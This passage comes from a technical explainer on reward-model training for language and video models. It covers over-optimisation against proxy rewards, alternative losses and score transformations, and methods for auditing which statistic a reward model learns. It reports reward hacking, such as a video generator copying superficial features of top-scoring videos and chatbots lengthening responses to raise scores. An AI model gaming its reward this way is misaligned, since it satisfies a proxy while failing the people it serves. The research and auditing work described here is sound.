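The constants α and γ differ between the two methods and between proxies. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger γ means they fade sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

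Larger proxies had a smaller γ, so they withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't. At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

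These differences between proxies come from estimation error. The gold model gives each response one score, so there is no disagreement, and the mean, median and every quantile are the same. The experiment therefore can't show the harm from estimating the wrong statistic. Gao and colleagues name a similar gap, between the labels and what people actually want, as the main limitation of their work. They attribute the falling gold scores mostly to proxies failing on responses unlike their training data, because simple random noise would have slowed the gains without reversing them.

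### How the peak depends on the amount of data

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies with logistic loss on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

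They selected among these responses using best-of-n and exponential tilting. Exponential tilting weights each response in proportion to e^(r/β) and takes the weighted average of the gold scores. This approximates the optimum of the KL-penalised objective without training a language model, so it can't show what happens when training produces new kinds of response.

With both methods, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of log M. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. The table shows how well different curves fitted the results from ten training-set sizes. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

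| Proxy | Labels | Selection | R² for √(log M) | R² for log M | R² for √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. The difference was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, but tests on noiseless labels favoured √(log M) for the two larger ones.

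The noisy labels changed what the logistic loss estimates. Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, giving the first response a probability of σ(difference in gold scores) of winning, and about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for these labels, so with unlimited data the loss would recover the differences in gold score, whereas with noiseless labels it would recover only the order of the responses. The noise didn't change the ideal order, but it made that order harder to learn from limited data.

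The number of prompts and training steps increased with the number of comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each training step used 600, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and allowed one step, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 steps. The curve therefore shows the combined benefit of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the square root in a simplified model, where gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of these are relevant to a new prompt, the choice is among about 2pM known responses. The best of m normal draws is at most s√(2 log m) above the average, and a KL divergence of K allows a gain of at most s√(2K). Together these give

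gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

They conclude that developers should let K grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, where the KL divergence is roughly log n, this means increasing n approximately in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The formula implies that the gold score levels off rather than declines. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected gold score given the comparisons. With this proxy, the average gold score of the selected responses always equals their average proxy score, as with the calibrated means in the previous section. Over-optimisation occurs in practice because trained proxies aren't exact conditional means.

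### A penalty on the sum of scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that logistic loss makes the lengths of a reward model's final hidden states vary excessively. The model computes its scores from these vectors, so a long one can produce an extreme score. They consider this variation the main source of over-optimisation, by which they mean that a reward model becomes more accurate on familiar data while failing to generalise. This can happen before anyone optimises a chatbot against the reward model.

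The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the logistic loss when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. With one pair per prompt, a flexible model could avoid the penalty without changing any score difference. If two responses score 4 and 2, subtracting 3 from both gives 1 and −1, which sum to zero and still differ by 2. The penalty also doesn't limit the size of the difference, since 100 and −100 sum to zero too. In this case, it only fixes the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Any improvement on new data must then come from the penalty's effect on the shared network, so it reflects a change in estimation error and not in the statistic being estimated.

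Hong and colleagues used labels from a gold model to test their reward models on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models. The penalty improved robustness in all four combinations. In an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on better data, it also raised accuracy on the difficult comparisons in RM-Bench, a test of reward models, by more than 5%. They then used this reward model to train a chatbot. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, the chatbot's responses were 40% shorter and its win rate rose by 7%. The judge is independent of the reward model but may have its own biases.

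### Adding ties between good videos

The clearest test of a changed loss comes from video generation. For *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark single videos as pass or fail on criteria such as physical plausibility. In a trial, five annotators agreed on 77% of these marks but only 55% of comparisons between videos. The researchers then paired passing videos with failing ones, often from different prompts, and trained a reward model on these pairs with logistic loss.

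If the pairs are random, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and the resulting score estimates the log-odds of passing plus one constant shared by all prompts. Suppose one video would pass with 90% of annotators and another with 50%. The probability of a pair in which the first passes and the second fails is proportional to 0.9 × 0.5, and the probability of the reverse is proportional to 0.1 × 0.5. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, which is also the ratio of the two videos' odds of passing.

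To discourage reward hacking, Lian and colleagues trained on 350,000 pairs of a passing and a failing video, plus 150,000 pairs of passing videos labelled as ties. Each tie counts as half a win for each video, so the loss on it is lowest when the two scores are equal. The ties compress the scores, which no longer estimate log-odds but, with unlimited data, still rank videos by their probability of passing. For example, if half the videos pass 99% of the time and the other half 90%, the score difference is 2.4 without ties and about 1.4 with this mixture of pairs.

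The researchers used each reward model to train the video generator HunyuanVideo by reinforcement learning. They tested another loss that also treats two failing videos as a tie. The table includes two automatic measures of the generated videos: a benchmark score for how realistic the people look and a motion-quality score from another reward model.

| Training | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
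|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| No ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Ties between passing videos and between failing videos | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Ties between passing videos only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The generators differed in quality even though the three reward models used to train them were almost equally accurate. Lian and colleagues argue that without ties, a few passing videos get very high scores for superficial features, and the generator learns to copy them. Ties between failing videos are less justified, because one failure can be much worse than another. With a simpler reward model architecture, ties between passing videos also raised human fidelity, from 0.867 to 0.886.

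Most of the improvement in the table came from one component of human fidelity, which measures whether a person keeps the same identity throughout the video. That score rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while the anatomy score hardly changed. The paper gives no error bars, and the models trained with ties also had more training pairs, so the different loss function may not explain the whole improvement.

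Lian and colleagues also tried adding cross-entropy loss on the individual pass or fail marks. In theory this loss estimates the log-odds of passing, so adding it to ordinary training on passing and failing pairs wouldn't change what the model estimates. They added it to the version with ties instead. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.3%, but human fidelity fell from 0.900 to 0.883. They attribute the fall to a one-fifth drop in the average score gap between passing and failing videos.

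That explanation is incomplete, because their reinforcement learning method rescales the scores. It generates a group of videos for each prompt, subtracts the average of the group's scores and divides by their standard deviation, so shrinking every score gap by a fifth would not affect training. The added loss must therefore also have changed the relative gaps between videos or their order. For the same reason, ties can only help by changing the shape of the score distribution, for example by bringing the best videos closer together.

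### Capping score differences

The penalty in the Bayesian reward model described earlier keeps the optimal score difference finite even when a pair has only one label. It changes the scale of the scores and how far limited evidence can move them, but not which of two responses should score higher.

This reward model takes example comparisons as part of its input. Hong and colleagues reversed the preferences in some of these examples and measured how often the model's own choices reversed. Ideally, reversing 30% of the examples would reverse 30% of its choices. With 32 examples, the average gap between these percentages was 10 percentage points with the penalty and 25 without it. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained with examples had a gap of 26 points, so the improvement came from the penalty, not the Bayesian form of the output.

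They also used reward models to train a small language model in mathematics and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. A larger λ means a stronger penalty.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2% |
| Exact match with the correct answer | 50.4% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 51.4% |
| Bayesian reward model, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| Bayesian reward model, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

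Each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the Bayesian reward model's lead of 2.4 points over the Bradley-Terry model could be due to chance. The two models also had different base models, and only the Bayesian one received examples of correct and incorrect solutions. With eight examples, the theoretical cap on utility differences is 4.4 for λ = 0.1 and 2.8 for λ = 0.5. The tighter cap did worse, so the experiment doesn't show that capping differences helped.

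The reward in this experiment also differed from the capped quantity, because Hong and colleagues multiplied each response's utility by a positive number derived from its confidence score. As a result, the arbitrary constant in the utilities, which has no effect on the comparisons, can again change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose two responses have utilities of 1 and 2 and multipliers of 2 and 1, so that both get a reward of 2. Adding 1 to both utilities gives rewards of 4 and 3, while subtracting 1 gives 0 and 1.

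### Transforming the score after training

Developers can also transform a reward model's scores without changing the model. A transformation that preserves the scores' order doesn't affect the statistic the model has learned or the responses that best-of-n picks, but it changes the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

One example is the log-sigmoid transformation, which replaces a score r with log σ(r − c), where c is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, σ(r − c) is the probability of beating the reference. The transformation therefore turns the log-odds of winning into the log of the probability, which can't exceed zero. With β = 1, an increase in a response's chance of winning multiplies its weight in the optimum as follows:

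| Score | From 1% to 10% | From 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of winning | 11 | 11 |
| Log of the probability of winning | 10 | 1.1 |
| Probability of winning | 1.09 | 1.09 |

With the log-sigmoid, reward rises a lot when a bad response improves but only slightly when a good one becomes nearly unbeatable. This removes the heavy upper tail that the result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* depends on, and reduces the influence of errors in very high scores. But it also gives little reward for fixing a response that 10% of raters reject because it harms them.

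Clipping scores at a maximum goes further, because every response above the limit ties. Best-of-n then has to choose among them arbitrarily.

Transformations can also change how responses rank when developers combine several scores. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, relative to a reference, and another scores 0.5 for both. The first has the higher total, at 2 against 1. After a log-sigmoid transformation, the totals are −2.1 and −0.9, so the second ranks higher. A transformation that preserves the ranking on a single score can therefore affect how much a strength in one attribute makes up for a weakness in another.

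### Ranks as rewards

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace each response's score with its rank among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. If a response scores at least as high as 95% of those responses, its reward is 0.95. They call this a quantile reward, but it doesn't measure the spread of human ratings for a response. A response could have a reward of 0.95 because its mean rating is high, even if a tenth of raters gave it the lowest mark. In contrast, Dorka's Quantile Reward Model uses a quantile loss to estimate quantiles of the ratings themselves.

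The transformation is meant to solve a computational problem. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum includes a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's responses, and rare high scores can dominate it. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of Z would need about 10^40 samples if scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1. DPO avoids estimating Z by comparing two responses, which makes Z cancel.

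Ranks avoid it in another way. If scores are continuous, the ranks of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

The language model can then learn from single responses. For each response, training minimises the squared difference between β log(π/π_ref) and the rank minus β log Z. This squared loss trains the language model, so it doesn't affect which statistic the reward model estimates.

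With β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the highest-ranked response 10 times as likely as before and the middle-ranked one about a fifteenth as likely. The KL divergence is 1.3, slightly below the 1.4 of best-of-10, and does not depend on how extreme the original scores are. This limits the damage from errors in the score but does not eliminate it. In the earlier example, where a perfectly estimated median ranked harmful responses in the top 1%, their share of the output would rise to 9.5%.

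Ranking each prompt's responses separately also discards the size of the differences between them. If the mean ratings for one prompt range from 3.0 to 3.1 and those for another range from 0 to 4, both sets become ranks from 0 to 1. Training then rewards a trivial improvement on the first prompt as much as a large one on the second.

Matrenok and colleagues compared their method with DPO and two similar methods, trying more than 200 settings for each. Their method consistently did best on chat, judged by reward model scores and AlpacaEval 2. On LeetCode programming problems, it passed 32.7% of tests on average, against 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL, which fits differences between untransformed rewards. The LeetCode reward was the share of tests passed, not a learned reward model's score, so this result isn't evidence about over-optimising a learned reward model. REBEL differs from their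 method in training on pairs as well as in using untransformed rewards, so its lower result doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains reward models with squared, quantile and logistic loss on the same judgements, then optimises against each and measures the target independently. Dorka's experiment with a risk-averse chatbot used the same reward model for training and evaluation, and the jailbreak study of distributional preference learning didn't train a chatbot. A single gold model can't provide this comparison, because its scores involve no disagreement.

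Researchers could instead simulate a population of raters with different tastes, for example by using several gold reward models whose scores share a common scale. They would then know the true mean, median and 5% quantile of the scores for every response. For each training pair, they would draw one simulated rater and record that rater's scores for both responses. The rater would choose the response with the higher score, so all the reward models being trained would learn from the same judgements.

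| Data given to the reward model | Loss | What the score should estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Squared | Mean |
| Ratings | Quantile, level 50% | Median |
| Ratings | Quantile, level 5% | 5% quantile |
| Choices | Logistic | Scores in the order of the Borda count |
| Choices, coded as 1 and −1 | Squared, on the score difference | Scores proportional to the Borda count, plus a constant |

The two models trained on choices serve as a control. If raters compare all pairs equally often, both models would rank responses in the same order given unlimited data, so any difference between them under best-of-n must come from estimation error. The three models trained on ratings use the same labels and link, so a difference between them could come from the statistic each loss targets or from how accurately the model learns it.

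Researchers could separate these causes by also running best-of-n on the true statistics. Suppose the target is mean worth. If selecting by the true median lowers it beyond n = 6, as in the earlier example, that decline is due to the statistic. If selecting by the trained median model lowers it further, the extra decline is due to estimation. More data should shrink only the extra decline, and using raters who agree should remove the decline due to the statistic.

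Reinforcement learning would need more care. Different losses produce reward scores on different scales, so researchers should compare the trained systems at equal KL divergence, not equal β. They should also tune the learning rate separately for each loss and repeat every run with several random seeds.

A final test would need real people who had not supplied training labels. It would also need many raters for each response, especially if the target is a low quantile. If a response harms a tenth of the population, a panel of 10 random raters has a 35% chance of including none of the people harmed. With 50 raters, the chance is about 0.5%.

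## Checking which statistic a trained reward model has learned

An auditor can't determine what a reward model's score estimates from the training loss alone, because filtered labels, margins, scarce data or extra passes through the training set can all move the score away from the intended statistic. The auditor has to compare the scores with the judgements of many raters on responses not used in training. Most developers instead report accuracy on a benchmark, which can't be used to identify the statistic.

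### What benchmark accuracy misses

Accuracy on RewardBench depends only on which response in each pair scores higher. Cubing every score would therefore leave the accuracy unchanged, even though it would affect training under a KL penalty.

Each pair also has one agreed answer. If every rater rates response X above response Y, then X has a higher mean and a higher value at every quantile, including the median, and it wins every comparison. A reward model can rank such a pair correctly whichever of these statistics it estimates.

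Newer benchmarks share this limit. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) test whether a reward model picks the one correct response out of four for most of their 1,865 prompts. They labelled a response as factually accurate or inaccurate only when two language models agreed, and they were conservative in choosing safety prompts where users might disagree about the right behaviour. These choices make the accuracy figures more trustworthy but remove the cases that would distinguish a mean from a median.

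*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to a controlled comparison of losses. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses, and trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
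| Squared loss on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Logistic loss on preferences | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Logistic loss with a margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Logistic loss weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Weighted loss, starting from the ratings model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best model trained only on ratings scored 0.3 points higher than the best one trained only on preferences, less than the standard error of about half a point. Training on both kinds of data gave slightly better results than training on either alone. When Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage of training, accuracy was 92.9%, no better than that of the ratings model they started from. The gain from combining the data therefore seems to come from information that only the direct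 comparisons contain.

These results show that both losses can produce a model that correctly orders most pairs that raters agree on, but not that the two models' scores estimate the same quantity or that either score matches the statistic that theory predicts for its loss. Wang and colleagues call the ratings model well calibrated, but they mean only that its scores usually stay within the range of the labels.

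Their filtering experiment has a similar limit. When they put back the 10% of tasks they had filtered out for wide disagreement, the model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using every annotation instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3%. If some of the removed disagreement was genuine, learning it would not have raised a model's score on RewardBench.

A reward model's benchmark score also depends on who labelled the benchmark. On the Chat Hard category, the best *HelpSteer2-Preference* model scored 85.7%, while a Skywork reward model scored 91.4%. The two were within about 2 points on the subsets labelled by people, but 11 to 19 points apart on those labelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

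### Recruiting enough raters

The audit starts with held-out prompts and responses and a panel of raters drawn from the population the score is meant to represent. Each rater should both rate and compare the responses, so that the auditor can calculate every candidate statistic from the same people's judgments.

If a share p of the population prefers the first response in a pair, the share in a random panel of n raters has a standard error of

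√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.6 and n = 100, this is √(0.24/100), or about 0.05.

| Raters per pair | Standard error | Range that contains 95% of panels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 30% to 90% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 41% to 79% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 55% to 65% |

If the true log-odds that a rater prefers the first response are 0.4, a 95% confidence interval from 100 raters typically runs from about 0 to 0.8, so even that many raters can barely establish that a majority prefers it.

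The number of raters needed depends on the statistic. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by √n, so for response a in the running example, which has a standard deviation of 4.9, the standard error is about 0.5 with 100 raters. Low quantiles need larger panels. If 5% of the population rates a response below some value, the share in a panel of 100 has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, nearly half of the 5% the auditor is trying to measure.

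An auditor can save money by using fewer raters per item and averaging over many items, as long as different people rate different items. If the same 20 people rate everything and happen to be generous, adding items won't correct for their generosity. An AI judge could also supplement a small panel. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language models to state the share of people who would prefer a response, using the average of several annotators' choices as the target. The auditor would first need to check such a judge against a large human panel on the same kind of items.

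### Testing the claimed statistic

To test whether a score is a mean, the auditor sorts the responses into bands by score and averages the residuals (rating minus score) in each band. If the score is a mean, every average should be close to zero. Suppose instead that it is a median, and that raters give 10 to a response they love and 0 to one they don't. Response a, which 60% of raters love, then scores 10 with an average residual of −4, while the version that only 45% love scores 0 with an average residual of +4.5. Negative residuals in the top bands and positive ones in the bottom bands are a sign that the score may not be a mean.

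A model that has memorised noisy labels can produce the same pattern, because its scores are too spread out. Counting the ratings above and below each score helps to tell the two cases apart. If the score is a median of a response's ratings, at most half of them are below it and at most half are above it.

The bands have to group responses by the model's score, because grouping them by true worth would make even an ideal model look biased. In the earlier example of predicting from one noisy rating, responses with a true worth of 2 get an average score of only 1.

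For a quantile, the auditor checks coverage, the share of ratings that fall below the prediction. If the score is meant to be the 5% quantile, this share should be about 5% in every band. On a coarse scale, where many ratings equal the prediction, the share below it should be at most 5% and the share at or below it at least 5%. If 12% of ratings fall below the prediction, the score overstates how satisfied the least satisfied raters are.

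The auditor would test all 19 quantile levels of Dorka's Quantile Reward Model against overall ratings computed with the model's own weights. If summing the attributes' quantiles has exaggerated the spread, too few ratings would typically fall below the low quantiles and too many below the high ones.

A useless model can pass the calibration and coverage checks. If it gives every response the average of all ratings, all responses fall in one band and the average residual is zero. The auditor should therefore also check that the model has a lower loss on the held-out ratings than the best constant score, using squared loss for a mean and quantile loss for a quantile.

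For logistic loss, the auditor applies σ to each score difference, groups the pairs by this predicted probability, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of raters who chose the first response. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and the expected calibration error is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. For pairs where 90% of raters chose the first response, the predictions will be about 96% if a margin of 1 has inflated the scores, or about 82% if label smoothing of 0.1 has compressed them.

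The dataset should list the two responses in random order. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used data that always listed the preferred item second, so its reliability diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities.

Grouping can also hide errors that cancel. In the running example, the fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts that 74% of raters prefer a to c and 76% prefer b to c. Both pairs fall in the 70% to 80% group, where the average prediction and the average observed share are both 75%. The group therefore looks perfectly calibrated, although the true shares are 60% and 90%. To detect such errors, the auditor needs some individual pairs with 100 or more raters each.

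Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found this problem in real data when predicting how people rank films and political parties. A separate classifier for every pair of items gave well-calibrated probabilities, but converting those probabilities into one score per item made the calibration poor.

### Published measurements of calibration

Researchers have recently begun to report the calibration of reward models, mostly on benchmarks with correct answers. Thies and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard by converting the scores of four responses into the probability that each is the correct one. Models with better calibration also tended to have higher accuracy. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small mistake can make a whole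 response wrong. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each score by the sum of the scores, which gives probabilities only if the scores are positive. Exponentiating the scores first fixes this.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also reports that accuracy and calibration improve together. Its three models had accuracies of 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9% on RewardBench, and calibration errors of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2%.

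*WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3% on RM-Bench after Platt scaling, which uses half of the data to fit two numbers, a and b, and turns each score difference D into a confidence of σ(aD + b). The low error on the other half shows that a larger difference goes with a higher chance of being right, but not that the differences are log-odds, because a can correct any error of scale. An auditor can test whether they are log-odds by fitting a and b and checking that a is close to 1 and b is close to 0.

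None of these measurements shows whether a reward model's predictions match the share of raters who prefer each answer. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the benchmark's correct answer in every pair. A reward model that gives that answer an 80% probability every time matches the raters exactly. But the answer it favors is correct 100% of the time by the benchmark's labels, so its calibration error on the benchmark is 20 percentage points. It could reduce that error only by predicting more agreement than there is among the raters.

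### Items that split the raters

A score can fail the tests above because of estimation errors, without revealing what it does estimate. The auditor can find out more from pairs of responses on which the candidate statistics disagree. Three types of pair are enough to separate the four statistics discussed so far:

| Worth of X | Worth of Y | Mean favours | Median favours | 5% quantile favours | Most raters prefer |
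|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30% of raters, 2 to the rest | 3 to everyone | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 to 80% of raters, 0 to the rest | 3 to everyone | X | X | Y | X |
| 2, 5 and 9 to three equal groups | 3, 6 and 1 to the same groups | X | X | X | Y |

Each statistic gives a different sequence of winners down the table. For example, a score that favours Y, then X, then Y reflects raters' choices between the two responses. A model trained with logistic loss ranks by Borda count, which also depends on other responses. The auditor should therefore compute each response's average win rate against a sample like the training data, and use pairs where the response with the higher rate is also the winner in the last column.

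One pair of each type would prove little, because any reward model makes mistakes. With 50 pairs of a type, a model that favoured X or Y at random would have less than a 2% chance of picking X at least 33 times. The set should also include pairs on which all raters agree. If the model often gets those wrong, its choices on pairs that divide raters may reflect a poor fit, or a preference for something irrelevant such as length, more than any statistic.

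The auditor needs a preliminary panel to find such pairs, and should then measure them again with different raters. With a small panel, some pairs will look divisive by chance, and an auditor who chooses the most extreme pairs will tend to pick those.

Ratings or full rankings matter here because pairwise shares can't always reveal opposing camps. Thies and colleagues show that a model can therefore predict opposing camps that don't exist while its pairwise predictions stay perfectly calibrated.

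### Retraining on a different mix of pairs

An auditor with access to the training data can also test whether the ranking depends on which responses the raters compared. The easiest way is to keep the existing labels, reweight the pairs, and retrain. For example, the auditor could halve the weight of every pair that includes an obviously weak response. With unlimited data and a flexible model, reweighting wouldn't affect a mean or a quantile learned from ratings. It can change a Bradley-Terry ranking when one score per response can't fit all the preferences. For instance, reducing the weight of pairs that include response c can move response a ahead of response b.

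Retraining alone changes some rankings. The auditor should therefore train several models on each mix, with different random seeds, and check whether rankings differ more between mixes than within them. If the extra changes are mostly among divisive responses, the score probably depends on the mix in the way the Borda theorem predicts. If responses that everyone agrees about change rank just as much, the more likely cause is that some kinds of response now have too little weight for the model to learn them well.

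Without access to training, the auditor can still use the panel's comparisons to fit one free score for each response, once under each set of weights. The fits take seconds and show whether these raters' preferences could produce a shift, but not whether the actual reward model has one.

### Repeating the tests after optimisation

A reward model may pass every test on ordinary responses but fail on those selected by optimisation, since these are the least like its training data. The auditor should collect new ratings for responses selected by best-of-n sampling at several values of n, and for responses from several points in a reinforcement learning run. When a score presented as a mean fails this test, the average residual is typically near zero at n = 1 and becomes steadily more negative as n grows.

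Testing the mean and the coverage on the same best-of-n winners helps to explain why their scores differ from their average ratings. Suppose a score estimates the median perfectly and best-of-n picks the risky response from the earlier example. Its score of 5 passes the coverage test for a median, but its average rating is −5.5, so the problem is the choice of statistic. If a score fails the coverage test as well, it no longer estimates the median accurately.

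Benchmark accuracy predicts some results of optimisation much better than others. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests, mostly of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. Each model's average result on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. Most of the tests have right answers, so the correlation provides little evidence about responses that people disagree about.

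They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark did about equally well. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins, even if the reward model had a top score.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used ArmoRM to measure the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. One reason is that accuracy counts all wrong orderings equally, however harmful they are. The paper proposes ignoring an error if the wrongly favoured response still scores below the language model's current average, because training won't make such a response more likely. This usually raised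 the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

The same paper shows that a correct score can even slow training down, so passing a calibration test doesn't guarantee that training will go well. In a simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a more common one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. Training first moved towards the common output and stalled there. When the researchers gave that output an incorrect reward of −1, training reached the best output sooner.

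Other studies also find that a reward model's benchmark score is a weak guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better chatbot, and that training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise scores by making responses longer. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy by using each to train a language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one language model kept improving on independent tests while the other's results collapsed.

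Benchmarks built around individual users' preferences still only weakly predict how reward models perform after optimisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three such benchmarks rank reward models with how the models rank after optimisation. Its own benchmark had the highest rank correlations, at 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Correlations for the other two ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

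An auditor should also sample responses from a model trained with the algorithm the developer plans to use, because different algorithms can expose different errors in the reward model. Wang and colleagues used one reward model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, and the resulting chatbots scored 58.6 and 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult prompts. The second algorithm raised the reward much more and also made the responses longer. An audit of responses from the first run could miss errors that appear only in the second.
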